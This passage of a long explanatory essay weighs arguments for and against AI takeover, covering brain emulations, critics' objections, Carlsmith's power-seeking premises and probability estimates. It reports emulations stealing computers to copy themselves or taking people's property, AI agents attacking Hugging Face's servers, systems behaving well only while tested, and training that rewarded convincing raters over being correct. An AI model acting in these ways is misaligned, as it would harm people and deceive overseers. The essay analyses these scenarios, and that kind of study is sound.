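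Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) raises another objection, that exponential growth can't go on forever in a finite system. This rules out many years of monthly doubling. If energy use grew as fast as output, it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth after about 13 doublings. But the emulations in the example need fewer than seven doublings to produce half of all output, and total output has only doubled by then, so the planet's limits might come too late to prevent displacement.

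Slower growth of the emulations would mainly delay the result, as long as they kept growing and the rest of the economy did not.

| Time for the emulations' output to double | Time to grow from 1% to half of all output |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 6.6 months |
| 3 months | 20 months |
| 1 year | 6.6 years |
| 7.5 years | 50 years |

In the last row, the emulations' output grows only about twice as fast as the world economy does now. Caplan said he would be amazed if emulations doubled the world's growth rate, and in this case they never quite would. Governments would have fifty years to respond rather than seven months, for example by taxing emulations or giving everyone a share in the companies that own them. The assumption that the rest of the economy doesn't grow also favors Hanson's argument. If human workers used the emulations to become more productive, it would grow too, and the emulations'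 share would rise more slowly or stop rising.

### Would people keep their property?

People who lost their jobs this way would not necessarily lose control. Hanson expects owners of land and of businesses that make or supply machines to become rich very quickly, and hopes that ordinary people will live like retirees on their investments. Caplan argued on Econlib that the robots would dominate people no more than ordinary workers dominate a company's shareholders. That is reassuring mainly for people who own shares, since anyone whose only asset was their labour would depend on relatives, charity or the state.

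Even the shareholders might find it hard to stay in charge. If emulated managers ran 1,000 times faster than people, they would experience 1,000 years between annual shareholders' meetings. Hanson himself expects slow human committees and regulators to become marginal. The shareholders could keep their legal rights while understanding less and less of what their companies were doing.

Caplan also worries about what emulations with ordinary human psychology would do. Suppose each generation of them has only a 0.5% chance of taking people's property. If about 100 generations pass in one calendar year, the chance that at least one of them does so is

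1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39,

or roughly 40% a year. Caplan expects the risk to grow over time, as the emulations lose their social ties to biological people and start to see themselves as a separate group.

The calculation assumes that each generation decides independently. But a generation that inherits a working legal system has reasons to keep it, because the courts that protect people's property would also protect its own. Hanson relies on this point when he argues that emulations who shared laws, banks and friendships with people would be unlikely to attack them, since wars usually happen between separate nations or ethnic groups. He calls this only a "reasonable hope", though, and says he can predict little about what would happen after the first year or two. Emulations might also lack one of the reasons today's workers have to respect pensions, which is that most workers expect to retire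 themselves.

### Can people secure the computers?

Property rights are only useful if people can enforce them. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that the danger of emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation seems comparatively safe if owners can protect their processor time from theft, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if processor time is easy to steal.

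Theft by emulations would be especially dangerous because a group of them could use stolen computers to run more copies of themselves, and the new copies could help steal more computers. Human thieves can't use what they steal to copy themselves. People could also steal emulations. Hanson warned in 1994 that if pirates stole a single copy of an emulation, they might make millions more and force them to work as slaves.

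Eckersley and Sandberg apply the same test to whether scientists should publish their methods. Publishing them would make emulation safer if computers can be kept secure, but could make things worse if they can't. They lean towards openness because they see some reasons to think that computers can be secured. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to doubt this, although it is only one incident.

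They also think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. But missing data is a bigger obstacle than hardware, so computers will probably go on improving for decades while scientists map and record brains. The first human emulation might then arrive when there is already enough hardware to run it fast and in large numbers. They also suggest, with less confidence, that scanning brains before scientists fully understand them might be safer, because the initial population of emulations would be larger.

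### Who would hold the power?

Bostrom's story usually ends with a single machine in control. The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who has long promoted brain emulation, hopes that having many emulated people would prevent this. He thinks it is unrealistic to expect the world to cooperate on building a permanently friendly superintelligence, and nobody knows how to build one. People already live among others of roughly equal intelligence, and no individual can dominate everyone else. Koene wants emulation to create a similar balance, in which people could keep up with advanced AI.

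Koene's own premises make the balance look fragile. In *Embracing competitive developments* (2011), he argues that natural selection operates on minds as well as genes, and that minds without a strong drive to survive tend to become passive or lose out to those that have one. If so, the surviving emulations would be good at competing for resources, and a stable peace seems unlikely.

Copying could also upset the balance of power. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015) records Eckersley's view that money would be a more reliable source of power for emulations than it is for people today. A billionaire who can't manage people may build an organisation that fails, but an emulation could spend the same money on copies of itself that share a goal, so 1,000 times the resources might give it 1,000 times the capacity. Eckersley also feared that groups of emulations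 might attack each other pre-emptively. However, copies might not stay united for long. Hanson expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly, since copies' experiences differ from the moment they separate.

Even a stable balance of power among emulations might not protect biological people. In the late nineteenth century, the European powers kept a rough balance among themselves while they divided up most of Africa.

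If the emulations were obedient, power would belong to their owners. Caplan expects companies to copy the most docile workers they can find, so that people stay in charge of politics and business. Hanson doubts that extreme docility would be productive, particularly in work that needs creativity or initiative. If Caplan is right, the danger comes from whoever owns the most copies. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse to obey. A ruler with millions of obedient emulations to fly drones, monitor telephone calls and run ministries would need far fewer people to cooperate. A person would still be in control, so this would not be an AI takeover, but everybody else might have as little say as they would under one. The ruler would also depend on the emulations staying obedient, because they would guard the computers they ran on.

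## Why do critics call the story a fantasy?

Many people who call the takeover story a fantasy object to where it comes from, why people believe it or whom it helps, rather than to any of its six steps. Some say it repeats science fiction, and others call it religion in technical language. A third group thinks its believers project human greed onto machines, and a fourth says it helps AI companies by drawing attention away from harms AI already causes.

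### Is it science fiction?

In 2026 several employees of the AI company Anthropic said publicly that the systems they were building could kill billions of people. The computer scientist Cal Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether one is possible. He describes self-improving machines as a trope that Silicon Valley futurists have promoted since the 1960s, and says the trope lets people discuss "sci-fi scenarios" without dealing with technical details.

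The story owes something to fiction. When Turing said in 1951 that machines would take control, he referred to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a country that bans machinery for fear of what it might become. In *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, Spiegel (2024) links the idea of an intelligence explosion to the writers Stanisław Lem and Isaac Asimov as well as to I. J. Good, and concludes that fiction has fundamentally shaped what people expect of AI.

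A belief's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in a novel published in 1914. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and a year later he thought of the nuclear chain reaction that made real atomic bombs possible. Physicists had to study atoms to find out whether such a bomb would work.

Fiction can still distort the argument. Films need a villain and a fight that people might win, so their machines often become conscious, hate their makers and attack them. Omohundro's chess robot doesn't hate anyone, so critics who show that *The Terminator* is absurd haven't answered Omohundro or Bostrom. Fiction can also mislead people who believe the argument, because a detailed scenario feels more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely.

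Newport's stronger claim is that superintelligence is many technical innovations away. A reader of his essay objected that the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning without language, had gone from under 2% to a complete solution during 2026. This is somewhat exaggerated, because the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 99.9% for a model using features that OpenAI had designed, but 62.7% on the setup the foundation uses to compare models. Even a rise to 62.7% is a large gain in a few months, and it is better evidence about Newport's claim than the history of science fiction is.

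### Is it a religion?

In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) argues that technical people rejected traditional religion and then recreated it. They expect an end of days, when machines overtake people, and a superior being that will run the world and that people should fear. He also compares AI companies to priests who had people build pyramids for a god. Translation software depends on fresh examples from millions of human translators, who receive no payment for them, but companies present the result as the work of an AI and keep the money. Lanier doesn't object to the software itself, and says many of the believers are great people.

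In IEEE Spectrum in 2008, the science writer John Horgan called the singularity, the moment when machines would outrun human understanding, a religious rather than a scientific vision. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, borrows the word "eschatology" from theology, where it means the study of the end of the world. He is suspicious of the excitement about artificial general intelligence (AGI) partly because people define it so differently, from doing economically useful work to being a new form of life.

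These resemblances prove little, because astronomers who track asteroids also warn of destruction from the sky. A better test is whether believers change their minds when the evidence changes, and the record is mixed. Good's date for his machine passed, as did Warwick's for robots as clever as cats, and later writers mostly kept the prediction and moved the date. But Good became more worried about the dangers as he learned more, and Schons became less confident that brain emulation would make AI safer.

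*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of sceptical arguments, quotes a more precise complaint from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He warns against arguments about future technology so powerful that it is effectively magic, because nobody can refute them. This is a fair criticism of anyone who answers every obstacle in step 6 by saying a superintelligence would find a way around it. Swoboda and colleagues come close to this when they discuss how people might stop a superintelligence.

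Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy are open to the same criticism. They suggest that even a tiny chance of superintelligence, multiplied by an infinite loss, outweighs the sceptics' doubts. In a footnote they mention Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God, and they concede that the point may be weak. It is weak, because the same multiplication would support any story that involves an infinite loss. Defenders of the takeover argument do better when they rely on evidence other people can check, such as METR's records of what AI agents have done.

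### Is it projection?

Elon Musk once gave the example of an AI built to pick strawberries that keeps improving itself until it covers the whole world in strawberry fields. In his 2017 BuzzFeed essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared this AI to a technology company, which also pursues growth without asking whether it should. He argued that Silicon Valley's capitalists imagine a superintelligence that will stop at nothing because they behave that way themselves, and that they had created "a devil in their own image" without realising it.

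The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, replied that people can accuse any belief of being a projection. For example, they could say that Einstein's black holes were a projection of his career, because he was a superstar who drew resources away from other fields. Alexander is also wary of such explanations in his own work. He says amateur therapists sometimes tell a woman who thinks her husband hates their children that she must secretly hate them herself, and are then shocked to learn that the husband is abusing the children.

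He also points out that the worry did not start in Silicon Valley. Bostrom was at Oxford, and Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking took the idea seriously before the billionaires did. Turing and Good, who came earlier still, didn't run technology companies either. Projection might explain why the story appeals to some rich people, but not where the argument came from.

Several of Alexander's readers thought he had misunderstood Chiang, who they believed was mainly using AI to criticise capitalism. Chiang's later remarks support this reading. According to Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he said that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it.

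If Chiang is right about companies, the takeover story becomes more plausible in one respect. Alexander observes that Facebook's employees know people enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has little incentive to act on this. An organisation can therefore understand what people value and still pursue something else, which is what Bostrom fears a machine would do. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* adds that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that its owners would fight any attempt to unplug it, as they would an attempt to unplug the New York Stock Exchange.

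### Does it serve the companies?

A company that says its product might take over the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the promise of transformative AI as central to companies' sales pitch to investors. This is a good reason to discount what their executives say, and a simple formula shows by how much:

odds after a warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

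Suppose, using invented numbers, that somebody thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. If an executive would give the warning 80% of the time whether or not the danger was real, because it attracts investors, hearing it should leave the odds unchanged. Suppose instead that a researcher would lose money by speaking out, and would do so 40% of the time if the danger were real but only 10% of the time if it weren't. That warning should raise the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. A speaker's self-interest can therefore mean that a warning is no evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. His warnings are harder to explain by commercial interest.

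In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, Milton Mueller, who studies internet policy, calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". In his white paper *The Myth of AGI*, he traces fears of AGI to three related fallacies. His claim about distraction depends on his claim about the fallacies, because if a takeover is a real possibility, preparing for one is no more a distraction than preparing for a pandemic.

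Lanier gives his own example of distraction, in which anyone can print cheap drones that kill people. He thinks it would hardly matter whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI sent them, so governments should worry about the drones and not the algorithm. That advice is sensible whoever sends the drones. But Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that he underestimates a machine that can manipulate people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also didn't need any special hardware to take over its servers.

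### The distraction argument, step by step

Swoboda and colleagues set out the general argument in two premises. By "existential risk" they mainly mean the risk of human extinction.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies direct public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
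2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

Conclusion: talk of existential risk distracts from the harms AI causes today.

They think the first premise is weak because it confuses things that happened together with cause and effect.

| Claimed effect | Their objection |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation |
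| Executives dominate policy debates | They already had money and influence, and many academics signed the same warnings |
| Companies direct discussion towards the future | There is little evidence of this, and companies respond publicly to current problems such as biased image generators |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks |

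The second premise assumes that attention to one danger must take attention away from another. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that interest in AI ethics stayed steady or grew while existential risk was in the news. They accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

The paper is right that critics haven't shown that talk of extinction draws much attention away from current harms. But its evidence doesn't rule this out, because interest in current harms might have grown faster if nobody had been talking about extinction. One of the paper's authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. That is a reason to check the evidence carefully, but not to reject it.

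Newport sees a different harm in the story, which is that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way. He blames this attitude for OpenAI's tests in July 2026, and compares them to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one wins a navigation contest. He admits that OpenAI may also have wanted a good score before selling shares to the public. If he is right, believing in superintelligence is dangerous whether or not anyone can build it.

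### Are people the real danger?

Critics also commonly argue that people should worry about human carelessness and malice rather than rebellious machines. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. They use "frailty" to mean ordinary limitations, such as ignorance, bias and recklessness, in organisations as well as individuals.

1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
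2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. They already have other good reasons to reduce those frailties.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on studying scenarios such as AI takeover.

Conclusion: there is little need to spend much on studying such scenarios.

Swoboda and colleagues find premise 5 the least convincing, because people may have to study a disaster to learn which frailties would cause it. The attack on Hugging Face supports their objection. Human carelessness contributed to it, since OpenAI had left out many of its usual safeguards. But OpenAI's staff could only know which safeguards mattered if they understood how a large group of agents might behave without them.

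Premise 1 is also doubtful. Several teams might each do careful research that becomes dangerous only when somebody combines the results. A defender could call the failure to foresee this a frailty too, but then every technological accident involves human frailty, and the advice to reduce it means little more than "don't make mistakes". Swoboda and colleagues add that some frailties may be incurable. Hinton and LeCun disagree so sharply about the danger that at least one of these leading experts must be badly wrong.

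### The comfort of being special

Defenders of the takeover story can also question their critics' motives. In 1950 Turing noted that people like to believe they are superior to the rest of creation, and he suspected that some resisted the idea of thinking machines for this reason. He thought such people needed consolation more than refutation. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy likewise say that sceptics often end up defending a "baseless claim" that human ability is unique. Spiegel suggests that machines which outperform experts, as some already do in radiology, may be a new "narcissistic insult" to humanity. The phrase recalls Freud, who said that Copernicus and Darwin had wounded human vanity.

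This counter-charge doesn't apply to every critic. Lanier says only that scientists don't yet know how the brain represents most kinds of thoughts, and he accepts that they may find out. The charge fits the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell better. In a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, she said she didn't believe a superintelligence would be indifferent to human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. That belief is comforting, and it conflicts with Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal.

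But whether a belief is comforting or frightening doesn't show whether it is true. Mitchell could be right if, for example, learning from human writing reliably gave machines human values. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer the sceptics' arguments, but they also classify them by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". Classifying arguments this way repeats the error in Chiang's diagnosis of Silicon Valley if it replaces showing that the sceptics are wrong.

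## Does the case for AI takeover need the brain at all?

If scientists proved that a brain can't be copied, one route to an AI takeover would be closed. Companies could still train language models, because their methods don't involve copying a brain. People would also still refer to the brain in arguments about AI, because they use it in four different ways.

### Four uses of the brain

- **Proof of possibility.** The brain shows that general intelligence can exist in a physical object that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts.
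- **A design to copy.** Engineers could scan a brain and emulate it.
- **A source of algorithms.** Designers could borrow some of the brain's methods and ignore the rest.
- **A yardstick.** The brain's activity gives a rough idea of how much computing power a machine would need to do the same work.

Most objections to emulation are objections to copying a brain. Even if scanning never becomes good enough for that, brains would still be examples of intelligence that designers could learn from, as they did long before anyone had mapped a whole brain. Convolutional networks, a type of program that recognises images, owe part of their design to experiments on the visual cortex of cats in the 1950s and 1960s. Designers could also still measure machines against the brain, just as James Watt measured his steam engines against horses without having to build a mechanical horse.

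If copying fails because data is missing, the other three uses of the brain are unaffected. But if Penrose is right that thought depends on a process no computer can carry out, the brain shows only that some other kind of machine could be intelligent, and counting the brain's operations per second tells us little. His argument from Gödel's theorem is weak, but an objection of this kind, if sound, would undermine the case far more than any problem with scanning.

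The brain's existence shows that matter can be as intelligent as a person, but it doesn't show whether engineers can find a way to arrange matter to be that intelligent.

### Birds and aircraft

Aircraft are the usual example of engineers matching nature without copying it. The Wright brothers watched how birds twist their wings to turn, but their aeroplane had propellers and a petrol engine, and they didn't need to understand feathers to build it.

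In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo uses the comparison to argue against people who think the brain's complexity makes advanced AI a distant prospect. He argues that evolution typically produces things that are complicated, mysterious and efficient, even when a simple, wasteful design would work almost as well for human purposes. We should therefore expect the brain to look complicated whether or not intelligence is hard to build, so its complexity is almost no evidence either way.

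Tyler goes further in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, calling the brain an "extremely poor quality component" that engineers will probably replace early. Its quality depends on what they want from it. The brain is slow and hard to repair, but it uses very little energy.

Kokotajlo's argument removes a reason for doubt but gives little reason for confidence. Engineers found a simpler way to fly than birds use, but they haven't found a simpler way to do everything that animals do. For example, nobody has built a machine that grows from a single cell and heals its own wounds, as a mouse does. Before 1903, nobody could have known from looking at birds whether there was a simpler way to fly.

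Flight is also a single ability that is easy to recognise, whereas intelligence covers many. An airliner can carry hundreds of people across an ocean but can't land on a branch, and AI built without copying the brain may be just as uneven. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, calls its abilities "jagged". In February 2026 the leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, but struggled to count the objects in a picture or to recover from basic errors in long tasks. A faithful emulation of the brain would by definition have the whole range of human abilities, but there is no such guarantee for AI built in other ways.

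### The brain as a yardstick

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2020) is the most careful attempt to estimate the brain's computing power. Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating it.

1. Estimate the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do its tasks.
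2. Take a part of the brain that programs can already imitate, such as the retina, and scale up.
3. Use the brain's energy supply to calculate the most operations it could possibly perform.
4. Use the amount of communication inside the brain as a clue to how much it computes.

In a simple example of the first method, 10¹⁴ synapses each receive about one signal a second, and modelling each signal takes ten operations, for a total of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Carlsmith found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible.

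The third method relies on Landauer's principle, which sets the physical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations than that. Carlsmith did not consider this argument conclusive, but other evidence also pointed to lower numbers.

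Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second was more likely than not enough for a computer to do the tasks a brain does, and that there was less than a 10% chance it would need more than 10²¹. In 2020, ten graphics processors costing about $10,000 each could reach 10¹⁵. The high estimate for emulating a brain with fairly simple neurons is about 340 times that, because an emulation has to reproduce how the brain works, while Carlsmith asked only what it would take to do the same tasks. His estimates don't assume that the brain is built like a computer.

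They do assume that somebody has the right software, and producing it can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition program that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture. Training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many.

His colleague Ajeya Cotra used the brain estimates to forecast when companies could afford to train a human-level system. The blogger Scott Alexander explains her method in *Biological Anchors*. Cotra estimated how much computation the brain does, and then how much it would take to train an artificial network that does as much. She then estimated when enough computation would be available, allowing for better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending. Because nobody knew the required amount, she averaged several guesses. The largest, 10⁴⁵ operations, was an estimate of the computation done by all animal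 brains during evolution. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had taken about 10²³.

Cotra's central forecast was in the 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved it to about 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander blames the error mainly on her estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Relying largely on one study of image recognition, she expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year. Later data from Epoch AI suggested that they became three times as efficient each year. Over five years, the first rate gives a 3.7-fold improvement and the second a 243-fold one. When John Crox put the newer figures into an updated version of the model, its forecast for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

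Alexander says Cotra's answer would barely change if she had kept only the guess based on a human brain, so the strange guess about evolution had little effect. But this doesn't show that the brain is an accurate yardstick. Yudkowsky objected at the time that such comparisons had no reliable connection to what AI would need, and nobody can settle this before a human-level system exists. An error in the yardstick would change when step 3 of the takeover argument happens, but not whether it is possible.

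### Starting from trained AI

The best-known takeover argument of recent years is in a later report by the same writer. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, starts from three properties that an AI system might have:

- It outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion.
- It makes plans and carries them out using a model of the world.
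- Its model is accurate enough to show what it would gain from having power over people.

His six premises, all about events before 2070, are roughly these.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
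4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause great damage, say over $1 trillion.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential.

None of these premises mentions copying a brain. Carlsmith does use the brain as a proof of possibility, and argues that its limits on size, energy and speed are not limits on intelligence in general. He notes, for example, that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's clock can tick two billion times. (The clock says little about how fast a whole mind would run, as the slow Fudan simulation showed.)

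His argument also doesn't require a machine to improve itself within days or a single machine to rule the world, two ideas that critics often attack. Many systems, made by different companies, could collectively take power.

Premises 3 and 4 are the most controversial, because they require machines to have goals that their makers didn't intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways in which training can produce such goals, each with an experiment. In one, people gave AI systems feedback on their answers, and the systems became better at convincing people that the answers were correct without giving correct answers more often. This can happen whenever trainers reward something that only resembles what they want.

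In the other experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The reward had been correct, but the agent had learned the wrong goal from it. The experiment shows that an agent can perform well in training while pursuing a goal its trainers didn't choose, although a mistake about a coin is very different from a desire for power.

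An AI system would also need opportunities. According to Bengio and colleagues, the danger depends on how important the systems around the AI are, what it can reach (such as the internet or rented computers), and what it has permission to do. For example, a program that answers customers' questions has few ways to copy itself elsewhere.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks Carlsmith's argument into claims that researchers can investigate separately. One claim is that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. This matters because a system that recognised a test could behave well until the test was over. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues had cited experiments in which models distinguished tests from real use.

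The abilities of trained systems have also grown quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In May, METR reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, though by a looser standard of succeeding about half the time. METR considers its current tests unreliable for tasks longer than that.

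None of these systems is an emulation. The connections in their networks come from training, not from a scan of anyone's brain.

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, and that there was too little evidence to show how the danger would grow. Five months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though the attack fell far short of a takeover.

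### Multiplying the steps

A long chain of plausible steps can lead to an unlikely conclusion. Suppose that each of the six steps in the brain argument has an 80% chance of being true if all the earlier ones are. The chance that the whole chain holds is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

The first three steps are there to establish that people can build a machine with human-level abilities. Suppose that existing AI makes them unnecessary, because engineers can get there by improving the systems they already have. Only steps 4 to 6 remain, and

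0.8³ ≈ 0.51, or 51%.

Removing the brain from the argument almost doubles the probability. But these figures only illustrate how the probabilities of the steps combine, because nobody has measured any step at 80%. Treating the first three steps as settled is also generous, because existing AI doesn't yet match people at everything.

The steps are connected too. A machine that surpassed people by a huge margin at step 4 would be more likely to succeed at step 6. If somebody gives each of the last three steps an 80% chance without considering the others, the chance that all three are true could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. It would be 80% if the steps were always true or false together, and 40% if no two were ever false together.

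The number of steps can distort the answer as well. If a sceptic split each of the six steps into two and gave every part 80%, the overall probability would fall to 7%, even though the argument had not changed. Carlsmith warns about this, and also that people struggle to imagine the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones.

Carlsmith gave his first three premises probabilities of 65%, 80% and 40%, which multiply to about 21%. His overall estimate was about 5%, which implies a little under 25% for the last three together. Certainty about the first premise, with nothing else changed, would raise the total to nearly 8%. In 2022 he increased his estimate to more than 10%. He describes all these numbers as unstable and subjective, and admits that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

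He also calls the result a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen in ways that break one of his premises. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Different routes to the same outcome add up. If brain emulation had a 5% chance of leading to a takeover and trained AI had a 20% chance, and the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be

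1 − (0.95 × 0.80) = 0.24, or 24%.

Completely refuting the emulation route would reduce the probability of a takeover only to 20%. In reality, the routes share some steps, so better computer security, for instance, would make a takeover by either route less likely.

### Which objections survive?

The main objections differ in whether they apply to a copied brain, to trained AI or to both.

| Objection | Copied brain | Trained AI |
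|---|---|---|
| The brain is not a computer | Weak, since a computer might still simulate it | Does not apply |
| A map of the wiring leaves out too much | Strong against copying the wiring alone | Does not apply |
| Scientists lack the data | Strong at present | Does not apply |
| Nobody would know how to improve the copy | Strong | Does not apply |
| AI's abilities are uneven | Does not apply to a faithful copy | Applies, though the gaps are shrinking |
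| Programs don't understand or feel anything | Would not stop a capable machine | Would not stop a capable machine |
| No computer can match human thought | Decisive if true | Limits AI, but may not prevent a takeover |
| Research brings diminishing returns | Applies | Applies |
| Intelligence doesn't bring a wish to rule | Weak, since a copied person has human drives | Applies, but training can produce unwanted goals |
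| Other reasons may outweigh a reason to seek power | Applies | Applies |
| Experiments and factories take time | Applies | Applies |
| People could stop it | Applies, and a copy would be hard to hide | Applies, but smaller programs could escape more easily |

The four objections that don't apply to trained AI include the strongest ones against emulation. Even if they show that no one will run a human brain on a computer this century, they don't rule out a takeover by the kind of systems that companies are training now. The objections that apply to both kinds of machine mostly concern steps 4 to 6, which cover how far AI can improve, what it would try to do and whether people could resist it.

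### Could emulation research make AI more dangerous?

Trained AI and emulation are separate routes, but work on one could affect the other. Salamon and Shulman hoped that emulated researchers would make AI safer, since a copied person would start with human values. The careers charity 80,000 Hours adds that scientists would probably emulate simple animals first, which would give society some time to prepare. But the charity warns that others could use the same technology to build less safe kinds of AI.

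This could happen because scientists would understand parts of the brain long before they could run a whole one. Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning part and a steering part shows why that might be dangerous. If researchers first worked out how the cortex learns, an AI company could immediately use the method to build a powerful learner without the steering part that produces compassion and guilt. A complete emulation, which would include both parts, might come decades later or never.

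Engineers might also fill gaps in their data by training the emulation until it performed well. Finding some setting that makes an emulation useful is easier than finding the one a particular person's brain uses. Each repair would make the emulation more capable but less like its donor, whose good character is the main reason for trusting the emulation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that completing an emulation would reduce the risk of a takeover by ten percentage points, and stopping halfway would increase it by two. If these were the only outcomes, the research would reduce the risk on average only if its chance of completion were above one in six. Keeping partial results secret would help, but a project of this size would involve many laboratories and suppliers, and some of its methods would probably leak.

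Some kinds of brain research are more dangerous than others. Byrnes is enthusiastic about mapping the brain's wiring, partly because the map could help explain where human kindness comes from. It's also unclear whether partial emulations would add much to what AI companies can already do. The companies' recent progress has come mainly from more computing power and better training methods, and they may not need the brain's learning algorithm by the time anyone finds it. In that case, emulation research would do less harm than its opponents fear.
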